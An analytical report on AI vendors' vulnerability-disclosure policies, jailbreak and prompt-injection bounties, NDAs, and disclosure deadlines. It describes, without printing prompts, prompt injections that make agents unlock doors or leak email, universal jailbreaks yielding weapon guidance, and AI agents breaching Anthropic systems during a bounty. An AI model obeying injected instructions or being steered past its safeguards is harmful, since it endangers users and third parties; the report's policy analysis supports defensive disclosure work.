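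The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), not even an email address for security reports. About 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% an unpaid disclosure programme, and most of the others with a channel gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that supply models did better than average, with 48% mentioning AI flaws or products and only 8% lacking a channel. Among data science platforms, 68% had no channel.

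Piao and colleagues then counted how many policies accepted each type of flaw and how many ruled it out.

| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
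| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The figure for jailbreaking comes from only 11 policies, so one vendor changing its policy would move it by nine percentage points. Even then, it would be far below the figure for model extraction, which means copying a proprietary model or its contents, often by sending it many queries. Model extraction is just as specific to AI as jailbreaking, but the vendor bears the loss. Google told researchers that its models contain sensitive intellectual property.

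Eight of the policies cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI flaws of any kind, seven cited expected behaviour, five poor reproducibility and four low risk. Only two said that a patch was impossible. The argument that there is nothing discrete to fix is prominent in Google's and OpenAI's explanations, but it seems less common among vendors than the simpler argument that the harm is too small.

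The study sorts the companies into three groups. The 46 it classes as proactive explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of these actively encourage reports, with testing guides or severity scales written for AI, while 29 just add AI to their existing lists and eight send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel. Another 115 companies are silent about AI. The remaining 103 are classed as restrictive: 96 have no reporting channel and seven refuse AI reports. Google and Meta are among the nine that actively encourage reports, despite their position on jailbreaks, so a vendor can reject jailbreak reports and still take other AI flaws seriously.

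A vendor that says nothing about AI flaws might believe they are ordinary bugs that its existing policy covers. Piao and colleagues think it more likely that most such vendors haven't considered the question. Their comparison with spell-checkers favours exclusion, because a spell-checker will correct the spelling in an abusive letter and nobody could submit that as a bug. On this view, the public expects AI companies to prevent kinds of harm that it never expected other software companies to prevent.

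Recorded incidents give that expectation some support. Of 320 incidents in a public database that involved vendors in the study, 26% concerned discrimination or toxic content and 15% misinformation, and bounties seldom cover either category. Many of the incidents happened without a jailbreak, so a bounty for jailbreaks would have done little about them. The database relies heavily on news stories, however, so it probably misses attacks that vendors fixed quietly.

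The paper first appeared in September 2025, and the researchers revised it in January 2026 under the title *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. The revised abstract gives the same shares for missing channels and AI risks and the same number of companies in each posture. It mentions a comparison with 320 incidents and 260 academic articles, while the abstract of *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, the source of the figures above, gives 1,130 and 359. The larger numbers are the totals before filtering.

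### Where excluded reports go

Much of Google's reasoning is about prizes. A rule for deciding who reported a jailbreak first matters little if nobody is paid. The reasoning doesn't rule out an unpaid channel where someone reads and answers jailbreak reports. Vendors could even pay for the reports. Under 0DIN's *Program Scope*, Mozilla's generative AI bounty pays $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights, so Mozilla, like the vendors, treats most single jailbreaks as worth little.

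Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternative channels that Google offers. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action". Google didn't acknowledge their report or give them a way to track it. There is also a form for legal complaints, where users explain why the content is unlawful in their country. Google warns on the form that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Both channels are designed for complaints about a particular answer, and neither lets a researcher describe a universal jailbreak, a technique that produces hundreds of such answers.

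SpaceXAI at least has an email address for such reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. By June 2026, xAI's *Trust & Safety* page promised that "we take every report seriously". Someone may have acted on his email without writing back, and one unanswered message can't establish how the company treats other reports. But Barton-Cooper couldn't tell whether the jailbreak still worked or whether to warn anyone else.

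Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work, and it planned grants for selected researchers to study them, partly to learn how to judge their impact and recognise duplicates. The grants would fund research without committing Google to paying for every reworded jailbreak. A feedback button also has a practical advantage over email, since it could in principle send the conversation and exact model version with the complaint. Google struggles to reproduce reports partly because they lack such details.

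Exclusion also leaves researchers freer to talk. Google says "we buy bugs, not silence", but anyone who wants a reward must give it reasonable notice before publishing. A researcher who reports a jailbreak with the thumbs-down button hasn't signed anything, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their jailbreak bounties to keep information confidential. This freedom is least useful for the most dangerous findings, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider unsafe to publish before the vendor has blocked them.

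Researchers may also lose legal protection. Meta promises not to sue or call the police over research if it decides that the person followed its bounty terms "in reporting a security issue". Someone who reports a jailbreak may not qualify, because Meta decides what counts as a security issue. Meta also promises not to pursue clear good-faith violations of its policies, which might still protect them. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Google says this exception allows researchers to report flaws through the feedback buttons.

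### Fear of liability

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a less creditable reason for a vendor's silence. In a negligence case, plaintiffs must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if its own files prove it knew about the danger. If a criminal used a jailbreak to plan an attack, a vendor that had logged the same jailbreak six months earlier and done nothing would be in a worse position in court than one that had never heard of it. This would give vendors a reason to avoid receiving reports, or at least acknowledging them. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might hesitate to document risks for this reason.

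There is little evidence that fear of liability has influenced any vendor's policy on jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main example is OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after a public backlash. The episode shows that an AI company worries about being sued, but OpenAI is one of the two companies that pay for jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no internal document or employee's account linking liability to the exclusions at Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, and they say only that liability "may" encourage vendors to ignore reports.

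Fear of liability better explains why a company would have no reporting channel than why it would leave messages in one unanswered. Barton-Cooper still has the email he sent to xAI, and the automated response suggests that it arrived. A lawyer for future victims could use both to argue that the company ignored a warning. Understaffing would explain unanswered messages just as well, and Google's published reasons are enough to explain its exclusion of jailbreaks without a hidden motive.

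### Prompt injection and the line between content and security

Content problems were easier to separate from security problems when chatbots only produced text. An AI agent can also send email, change files or operate devices, so a bad output may be an action that harms someone else. Google's examples of flaws that qualify for payment include a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. The most serious of the programme's eight categories covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* explains.

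Prompt injection therefore appears both among the flaws Google excludes and among those it pays most for, depending on who suffers the effect. In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted injections that affected a victim and rejected jailbreaks in the user's own session. Microsoft had a similar rule in December 2024 against paying for injections whose results only the attacker sees. Even a vendor with no AI policy may treat injections the same way. Piao and colleagues found that the company behind Cursor, a coding assistant, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent, although the company's disclosure policy didn't mention AI.

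Bounties for attacks on agents have also weakened the argument about reproducibility. OpenAI's public safety bounty, which excludes general jailbreaks, accepts attacks on agents if they work about half the time, according to Particle News' *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty to catch AI abuse*. Vendors can evidently set a minimum success rate and ask reporters to demonstrate it. This approach isn't specific to agents, so vendors could apply it to jailbreaks too.

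xAI's contact file doesn't separate injections by their victims. It sends prompt injection and jailbreaking to the same safety address, outside the bounty. Someone who finds that a hidden instruction can make the company's assistant leak a private file has to guess whether this is a model safety issue, which earns nothing, or a product security issue, which might earn thousands of dollars.

Judging a flaw by who it affects works well for a stolen email but badly for the most dangerous jailbreaks. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the victims are outside the session and may never have used the product. When Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, they affected only their own sessions, yet the US government imposed export controls on the model. Google's older rule about harm that is already possible with other tools handles such cases better, because it would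 not exclude a jailbreak that gave attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere. But Google's general exclusion of jailbreaks still applies to such a jailbreak, however much harm the model's answer could cause.

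## The case for paid, confidential reporting

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some of the jailbreaks that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude from their bounties. They offer tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer detailed questions about biological threats. In return, the finder signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids telling anyone else about the jailbreak.

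### Why vendors pay, and why they want secrecy

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that a malicious researcher who finds a universal jailbreak may sell it on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. A vendor doesn't necessarily have to outbid criminals. For example, a finder who could get $60,000 from a gang might prefer $35,000 from Anthropic, because the gang might not pay and the police might investigate.

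This argument applies only to people who would sell to either side. An honest researcher might report the jailbreak without payment if there were somewhere to send it, and a terrorist who wants to use it has no reason to sell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite no actual sale, so it is hard to judge how many people a bounty persuades to report.

A bounty also costs the vendor little when nobody finds anything. Staff testers draw a salary whether or not they find flaws, whereas a bounty hunter gets paid only for a valid report, and usually only for being first. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) cites a rough calculation that running a bounty for a year costs less than hiring two more software engineers. The vendor still has to pay people to sort the reports, and it saves money partly because hunters do some of the work unpaid. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the supply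 of hackers on Bugcrowd grew faster than demand. Duplicate reports increased, and the expected reward for a valid report fell.

Secrecy matters more for biological jailbreaks than for most software bugs. To prove a jailbreak works, an entrant has to get the model to write the answers that its safeguards should withhold. The vendor then has to check whether those answers are accurate. Publishing the evidence would spread dangerous information even if the jailbreak no longer worked. The test questions are sensitive too, because they show what the vendor thinks an attacker would need to know.

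### A model of the race between hackers

Gal-Or and colleagues treat a software bounty as a two-stage game. The vendor first chooses when to release its product and how much to pay for bugs. Ethical and malicious hackers then see those choices and decide how hard to search. Only the first person to find a severe bug gains anything from it. An ethical hacker receives the bounty *p* and a reputation boost worth *r*, while a malicious hacker makes an illicit gain *W*.

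Suppose *n* expert ethical hackers and *m* malicious ones are searching. *K* is the likelihood that the released product still contains a severe bug, and *c* and *d* measure how costly effort is for each group. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their own effort, each hacker's effort is:

- ethical hacker: *K*(*r* + *p*) / [*c*(*n* + *m*)]
- malicious hacker: *KW* / [*d*(*n* + *m*)]

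In the model, a higher bounty makes ethical hackers search harder, so they are more likely to find the bug first, but it doesn't change how hard malicious hackers search. In an alternative version, where a hacker's chances depend on the ratio of their effort to everyone else's, a higher bounty also makes malicious hackers search less.

No hacker in either version of the model switches between helping the firm and attacking it. The model therefore supports using bounties to find bugs before attackers do, but it doesn't test Anthropic's argument about the black market. Earlier work by Zhou and Hui, which Gal-Or and colleagues summarise, is closer to that argument. It found that bounties suit firms that are poor at finding their own bugs, or that face many hackers who would cooperate for a reasonable price.

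The model also gives the bounty that maximises the vendor's profit. If *T* is the vendor's loss when an attacker finds the bug first, the best bounty is:

*p* = ½(*T* + *cW*/*d* − *r*) − *c*(*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* − 1) / (2*mK*)

The vendor should pay more when an attack would cost it more, when attackers stand to gain more or when a severe bug is more likely. It can pay less if finders gain a lot of prestige. An NDA reduces that prestige because researchers can't show anyone what they found. Suppose the lost prestige is worth $10,000 to a researcher. Under the formula, with the release date fixed, the vendor should add only $5,000 to the bounty. The researcher's total reward then falls by $5,000, so they search less. The vendor may still consider secrecy worth the reduced search effort.

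Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a vendor earns more with a bounty whenever its best bounty is above zero. This is not very surprising, since a vendor that gained nothing from paying could set the bounty at zero. Some of the extra profit comes from preventing ethical hackers from publishing bugs without warning, which costs the vendor some fraction of what an attack would. The model assumes that a bounty stops this completely. In the abstract of a 2025 version, Gal-Or and colleagues say that bounties can raise profits when the rewards to ethical and malicious hackers are comparable after allowing for effort.

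Users may not share the benefit, because a vendor with a bounty expects hunters to catch some of the remaining bugs. It therefore gains less from further testing and releases its product earlier, with more bugs in it. Gal-Or and colleagues leave open whether society is better off. Users get new features sooner, but the product is less secure at first, and the vendor's control over disclosure makes it harder for users to see the risk. An AI developer in a hurry could likewise test a model's safeguards less before release, expecting bounty hunters to find some of the remaining flaws.

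Another result is that in a private bounty, where the vendor chooses who takes part, the best number of experts to invite depends only on the number of attackers. When there are many attackers, it is about half their number, so a vendor expecting 100 attackers should invite about 50 experts. Both companies' jailbreak bounties select their entrants, but neither company can know how many people are attacking its models.

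The model fits jailbreaks less well than software bugs because it assumes that whoever finds the bug first takes the whole prize. That is reasonable if a patch removes the bug for everyone. But two people can get past the same safeguards with different prompts, and a criminal who uses one jailbreak may lose nothing when a researcher reports another. Buying a jailbreak may therefore protect the public less than buying a software bug at the same price.

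### Anthropic's jailbreak bounty

Anthropic already ran an invitation-only bounty for flaws in its released models when it announced a new round in August 2024. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal if it made the model answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The round targeted safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. Applications closed on 16 August, and Anthropic chose who received early access.

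In May 2025, Anthropic raised its maximum bounty to $25,000 for attacks on an updated version of its classifiers, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). That round lasted only about a week, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic also opened a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks of its current models. It promised to contact successful entrants within seven days but didn't mention payment.

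The bounty now runs all year. Anyone may apply under the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. Accepted applicants sign an NDA and receive a set of harmful biological questions. They also get free access to a version of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers, which they may use only for authorised testing.

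To earn money, an entrant has to find a new universal jailbreak that produces highly specific answers. Anthropic alone decides what qualifies. It grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and pays up to $35,000 per jailbreak, on a sliding scale.

Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to reveal jailbreaks (including those Anthropic has fixed), test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may store, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further.

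After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic set up a separate channel for researchers who find cyber jailbreaks. It pays nothing but doesn't require an NDA.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI opened its first biological round in July 2025. Its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of OpenAI's questions in a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success. The *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* kept both prizes the following month.

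OpenAI changed the test for its next model but kept the top prize at $25,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened to applicants on 23 April, had only five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The $25,000 would go only to the first person to get all five answers with a single prompt without setting off moderation. OpenAI no longer offered a fixed prize for using several prompts. It invited people from a list of trusted testers and considered new applicants. Its NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

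On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher amount applied to GPT-5.6 and to GPT-5.5, which left the programme on 27 July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted must still sign an NDA. OpenAI said it would tell researchers about later changes to the models covered.

On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for other flaws. It covers hidden instructions that take over a user's AI agent, harmful actions by agents, and leaks of proprietary information, including a model's hidden reasoning. It also covers ways to evade account suspensions and other controls. The top award is $7,500, according to Quinn, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT.

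OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme and directs people interested in them to its private rounds. It pays nothing, for example, for jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone can find with a search engine. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take discrete steps to fix them, but it is hard for a jailbreak to meet both conditions.

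The Safety Bug Bounty seems to have paid out very little. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the programme had rewarded six reports in its history, and its recent average payment was $250, which was also the minimum. The post gives the programme's start date as July 2025, eight months before the public launch, so the six may include awards from an earlier phase. The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust. But it's also possible that few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and why.

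### What a jailbreak earns beside a security bug

OpenAI pays its highest bounties for ordinary security vulnerabilities. In *Security on the path to AGI* (March 2025), the company raised its maximum reward for exceptional findings from $20,000 to $100,000. On 2 November 2026 it increased its rewards again and added bonuses. Critical vulnerabilities in its main products now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones still earn up to $100,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

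The highest figure comes from multiplying the bonuses together. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that a flaw in a recently launched feature earns 1.30 times the base amount and a high-quality report 1.15 times. OpenAI's total is $171,925, so the top loyalty level, for researchers with a long record in the programme, must multiply the amount by another 1.15. The French technology site Clubic points out that this total is an illustration and that OpenAI had not paid it to anyone.

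| Programme | What earns the top award | Top award |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | An exceptional critical vulnerability | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | A universal jailbreak that passes the biosafety test | $50,000 |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | A new universal jailbreak that gives detailed biological answers | $35,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | An AI-specific flaw, such as a hijacked agent | $7,500 |

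One of OpenAI's own examples is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. According to Clubic, it would have earned $6,500 under the old scale and would now earn $51,577 with bonuses. A universal biological jailbreak was therefore worth more than seven times as much as the account takeover from July to November, but the two are now worth about the same.

The formula from Gal-Or and colleagues bases the bounty on the vendor's own loss, *T*, so a bounty that suits the vendor's profits could be far too small for everyone else. If strangers can read private chats, OpenAI may lose customers and face lawsuits. But if a jailbreak helps someone make a weapon, the company might bear only a small part of the harm, and so might pay too little to learn about the jailbreak.

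The low price may also reflect how many jailbreaks there are to buy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. At $50,000 each, 100 jailbreaks would cost $5 million. A vendor can limit this cost by paying only the first finder, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, or only for novel jailbreaks, as Anthropic does.

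### What an unclaimed prize shows

When nobody wins a bounty, the vendor has some evidence that its safeguards are hard to break. The strength of that evidence depends on who tried and for how long. Suppose 100 people enter and all fail. If each had the same independent chance of success *q*, the probability of 100 failures would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. This stays above 5% until *q* reaches about 3%, so the test can't rule out a success rate of about 3%. If 10,000 equally skilled people attacked the model later, about 300 of them could succeed.

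Attackers also have options that entrants lack. The GPT-5.5 round required a single prompt that worked on all five questions in one product. A criminal can try several prompts, use another product and stop after getting the one answer they need. Anthropic's ten-query standard for Constitutional Classifiers would also have excluded a jailbreak that got only nine answers.

The rules can also discourage good testers. If 50 equally skilled people compete for a $25,000 prize and one is certain to win, each can expect $500 on average, which won't pay for many days of expert work. Some testers may have a working jailbreak but refuse to sign an NDA. If a prize goes unclaimed, either nobody found a qualifying jailbreak or anyone who did chose not to submit it.

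A bounty may not cover the flaw a researcher finds. Under its March 2026 terms, Anthropic sought universal jailbreaks that revealed biological information. Amazon's Fable 5 jailbreak was narrow and concerned cybersecurity, so it would probably have earned nothing under those terms.

Confidentiality makes the results harder for outsiders to assess. When OpenAI announced its larger reward in July, it didn't disclose how many people had entered the GPT-5.5 round, how long they had worked or whether anyone had won. Participants can't supply those details either. Publishing the total numbers of testers, hours and awards would not help anyone attack the model, and it would let readers distinguish a serious test from one that few people attempted.

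A successful entry is easier to interpret, since it shows that the safeguards failed and gives the vendor an example to train against. Anthropic's programme also checks whether the company's monitoring detects an attack, which is useful even when the attack fails. Unlike a short contest, a year-round programme lets researchers test the safeguards again after the vendor changes them.

### Objections to the terms

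Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the two companies' bounties but object to NDAs that last after a jailbreak stops working. They write that researchers in software security used to accept an embargo of a few months and could warn affected parties privately in the meantime. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own faults, especially when it may not pay them.

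Secrecy before a fix is easy to defend, because criminals could copy the jailbreak. The argument is weaker after a fix, but the underlying flaw usually remains, so the old prompt could help someone find a variation that works. The harmful answers also stay harmful. These are good reasons to withhold prompts and answers permanently, but they don't justify permanently barring a researcher from saying that a safeguard failed and the vendor repaired it.

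Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an NDA that makes this distinction. It would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They could also tell governments about it. Anthropic sets a deadline when it reports flaws in other companies' software, and from January 2027 it will publish serious flaws after 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

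If the grading rubric is hidden, researchers can't predict whether a finding will qualify or check afterwards whether the developer graded it fairly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers have a reason to mark findings down, because developers like to advertise that their models survived outside testing. But a detailed rubric for biological answers could be dangerous to publish if it listed the facts that make a vague answer useful. It might also help entrants do the minimum needed for an award. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish enough for an expert to judge whether a submission meets the standard, which developers could probably do without revealing the questions.

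Private grading is riskier for researchers without an appeal, because they have to hand over the jailbreak before learning what the vendor will pay for it. If the vendor rejects it, the NDA may still prevent them from publishing it. Researchers who expect the vendor to reject half of all valid entries will value a $50,000 prize at $25,000 and put in less effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, complained about this when OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty.

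Developers need some discretion to reject slight variations on one jailbreak, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal to an independent expert when a decision is disputed. A developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include it. A developer that often overruled the experts would damage its reputation.

It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another vendor whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's terms prohibit disclosure outside the programme without the company's consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers all findings. Someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI and then finds it works on a Google model could break the agreement by telling Google. They could ask OpenAI for permission, but the Google model would remain exposed while they waited.

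Developers can pass on the warning themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that has arranged for its members to share such information. Sharing it this way would limit knowledge of a dangerous jailbreak to a small number of security teams. Outsiders can't tell how often members use the arrangement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish how often they do. They also want NDAs to let researchers report a jailbreak to every affected developer, as Anthropic's unpaid cyber channel already does.

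Some researchers decline to take part because of these terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter who had relevant interests but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask", and they note that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. If secrecy terms are the reason, they partly defeat their own purpose, because a jailbreak that someone might have reported privately becomes available to everyone. Allowing limited publication after a fix would reduce the vendor's control, but it might bring in reports that the vendor now first sees on social media.

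### The Cathedral dispute

Vendors and researchers can also disagree about the rules of an ordinary security bounty. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems while testing them under Anthropic's bounty programme. Cathedral's researchers had failed for several days before its AI agents found a way in through other companies' software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

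The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered some sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached Anthropic's source code or model weights, and that Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

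Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice, according to Inc. Russia, which cited The Washington Post. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious.

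Anthropic had a legitimate interest in a full account, since it couldn't otherwise be sure what the agents had seen. But it was also judging the conduct of a firm that had embarrassed it shortly before its stock market flotation. TechRadar could not establish whether Anthropic would pay. A researcher in the same position could lose both the reward and safe harbour protection if the vendor decided they had broken the rules.

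OpenAI announced its own arrangement with Cathedral on 2 November, alongside its higher security rewards. According to Clubic, Cathedral's researchers would work with OpenAI's staff and use its models to look for weaknesses in its systems. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* quotes Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praising OpenAI for "setting an important example" by working with outside security firms.

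## The case for coordinated disclosure, and for publishing at once

A researcher who signs OpenAI's or Anthropic's NDA may never get permission to describe what they found. Supporters of coordinated disclosure and of full disclosure both object to this, because they think no vendor should be able to keep a flaw secret forever. They disagree about the embargo, the period when a researcher holds off publishing so the vendor can fix the flaw. Supporters of full disclosure doubt that vendors use this time well, and think users are better off knowing about the flaw at once.

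### The argument for a deadline

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, popularised the 90-day deadline. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that, over more than a decade, many fixes took longer than six months and some never came. The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, which made the delays more serious.

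A deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. Before Project Zero existed, Google's security staff suggested a 60-day deadline in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010). By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under its 90-day rule and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google has no comparison group, so some of this improvement might have happened without the deadline.

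The record also depended on a rule, in place from February 2015, that allowed a vendor 14 extra days if its patch was nearly ready. Vendors fixed 1,629 of the next 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the extra time. Without the extension, about 15% of the flaws would have missed the deadline, instead of 3%.

Project Zero thinks that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers only a little, because the team usually publishes one part of what an attacker needs, and turning that into a working attack takes a lot of skill. People with that skill could find another flaw anyway.

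This reasoning only partly applies to jailbreaks. Anyone can paste a complete jailbreak prompt into a chatbot without developing it further. But keeping one prompt secret protects less if attackers have others to use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that two leading models each have tens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A researcher can also meet a deadline by announcing that a safeguard failed, without publishing the prompt.

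### Project Zero's new rules

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced that it would publish technical details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Previously, a vendor that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the patch. Project Zero has dropped those 30 days and its 14-day extension. It still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that someone else has published and cases where the vendor asks it to publish. Hardware makers may occasionally get more time.

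Project Zero gives three reasons, all connected with large language models. Attackers can use the models to find the same flaws during an embargo. They can also work out a flaw quickly from its patch, so withholding the details for another month protects few people. The team itself now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate over each one.

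Anthropic gave similar reasons when it shortened its own deadlines three days later. In a post quoted by ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, it argued that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone else using another model. The security analyst Himanshu Anand experienced this in April 2026, when he reported a flaw that let people take goods from an online shop without paying. He learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

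A long embargo gives criminals more time to find the flaw themselves. At Anand's rate, about 24 people would find it in 90 days and eight in 30 days. If one finder in 50 were a criminal, the chance that at least one criminal had found it would be roughly 38% after 90 days (1 − 0.98²⁴) and 15% after 30. The one-in-50 figure is an assumption, and Anand's case was probably chosen because it was extreme. Most flaws will have fewer finders, so a long embargo on them is safer.

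Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also warned that they might fix the flaws it reported ahead of more serious ones, or give up if the deadline was impossible to meet. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, predicted that software maintainers would burn out. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the vendors' objection fair, but said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline".

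Vendors are still far from meeting the 30-day deadline planned for 2028. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the team's reports and how long each took. By 3 November 2026, vendors had closed 57 of that year's reports, 54 of them within 90 days, 36 within 60 and 19 within 30. Two-thirds would therefore have missed the 2028 deadline, and the true share may be higher because the count leaves out reports that were still open. But vendors may work faster under a shorter deadline, which is the purpose of the change.

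Some people distrust Project Zero because Google owns it. In a comment under Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Ian McKellar wrote that Google benefits when the team reduces confidence in competitors' products, so the team has to hold Google to the same standard. The list suggests that it does, since five of the six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix by early November concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products. The oldest had been open for more than seven months.

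Under its new rules, Project Zero will no longer decide whether a flaw counts as fixed before it publishes. A fixed publication date makes that decision unnecessary. This would be especially useful for jailbreaks, where the decision is even harder because an attack might still work 1% of the time after a developer adds a new safety classifier.

Project Zero also doesn't let severity affect the date, because a serious flaw is no easier for attackers to discover than a minor one. This reasoning is less convincing for jailbreaks. Even if two jailbreaks are equally easy to find and still unfixed at the deadline, publishing one that helps people grow a pathogen is much worse than publishing one that produces rude poems.

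### The argument for publishing at once

Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) makes a clear case for full disclosure. Schneier thought secrecy made sense only if hackers couldn't find flaws themselves and companies would spend money fixing flaws that nobody knew about. He considered both assumptions false.

Schneier's explanation is mostly economic. A flaw harms users much more than it harms the company that sold the software, so the company treats it as a public relations problem. Publication makes that problem worse, which makes a fix worth paying for. By his account, companies ignored flaws that researchers reported privately, and called flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them but withheld the details. Companies began to fix flaws routinely only after researchers published the full details.

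Schneier accepted that a researcher could reasonably give a vendor a head start, but he thought this worked only because the vendor knew publication would follow. An NDA with no end date removes the threat of publication, so his argument counts against the jailbreak bounties even though the vendors pay for reports. He also wanted people to have the information to judge their own risks when buying software or choosing a government.

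Many people who jailbreak models post the results on X, sometimes on the day a model comes out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some dissatisfied researchers publish for attention or revenge, and others to force a quick fix. Longpre and colleagues add that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report, though neither explanation comes from the people who post.

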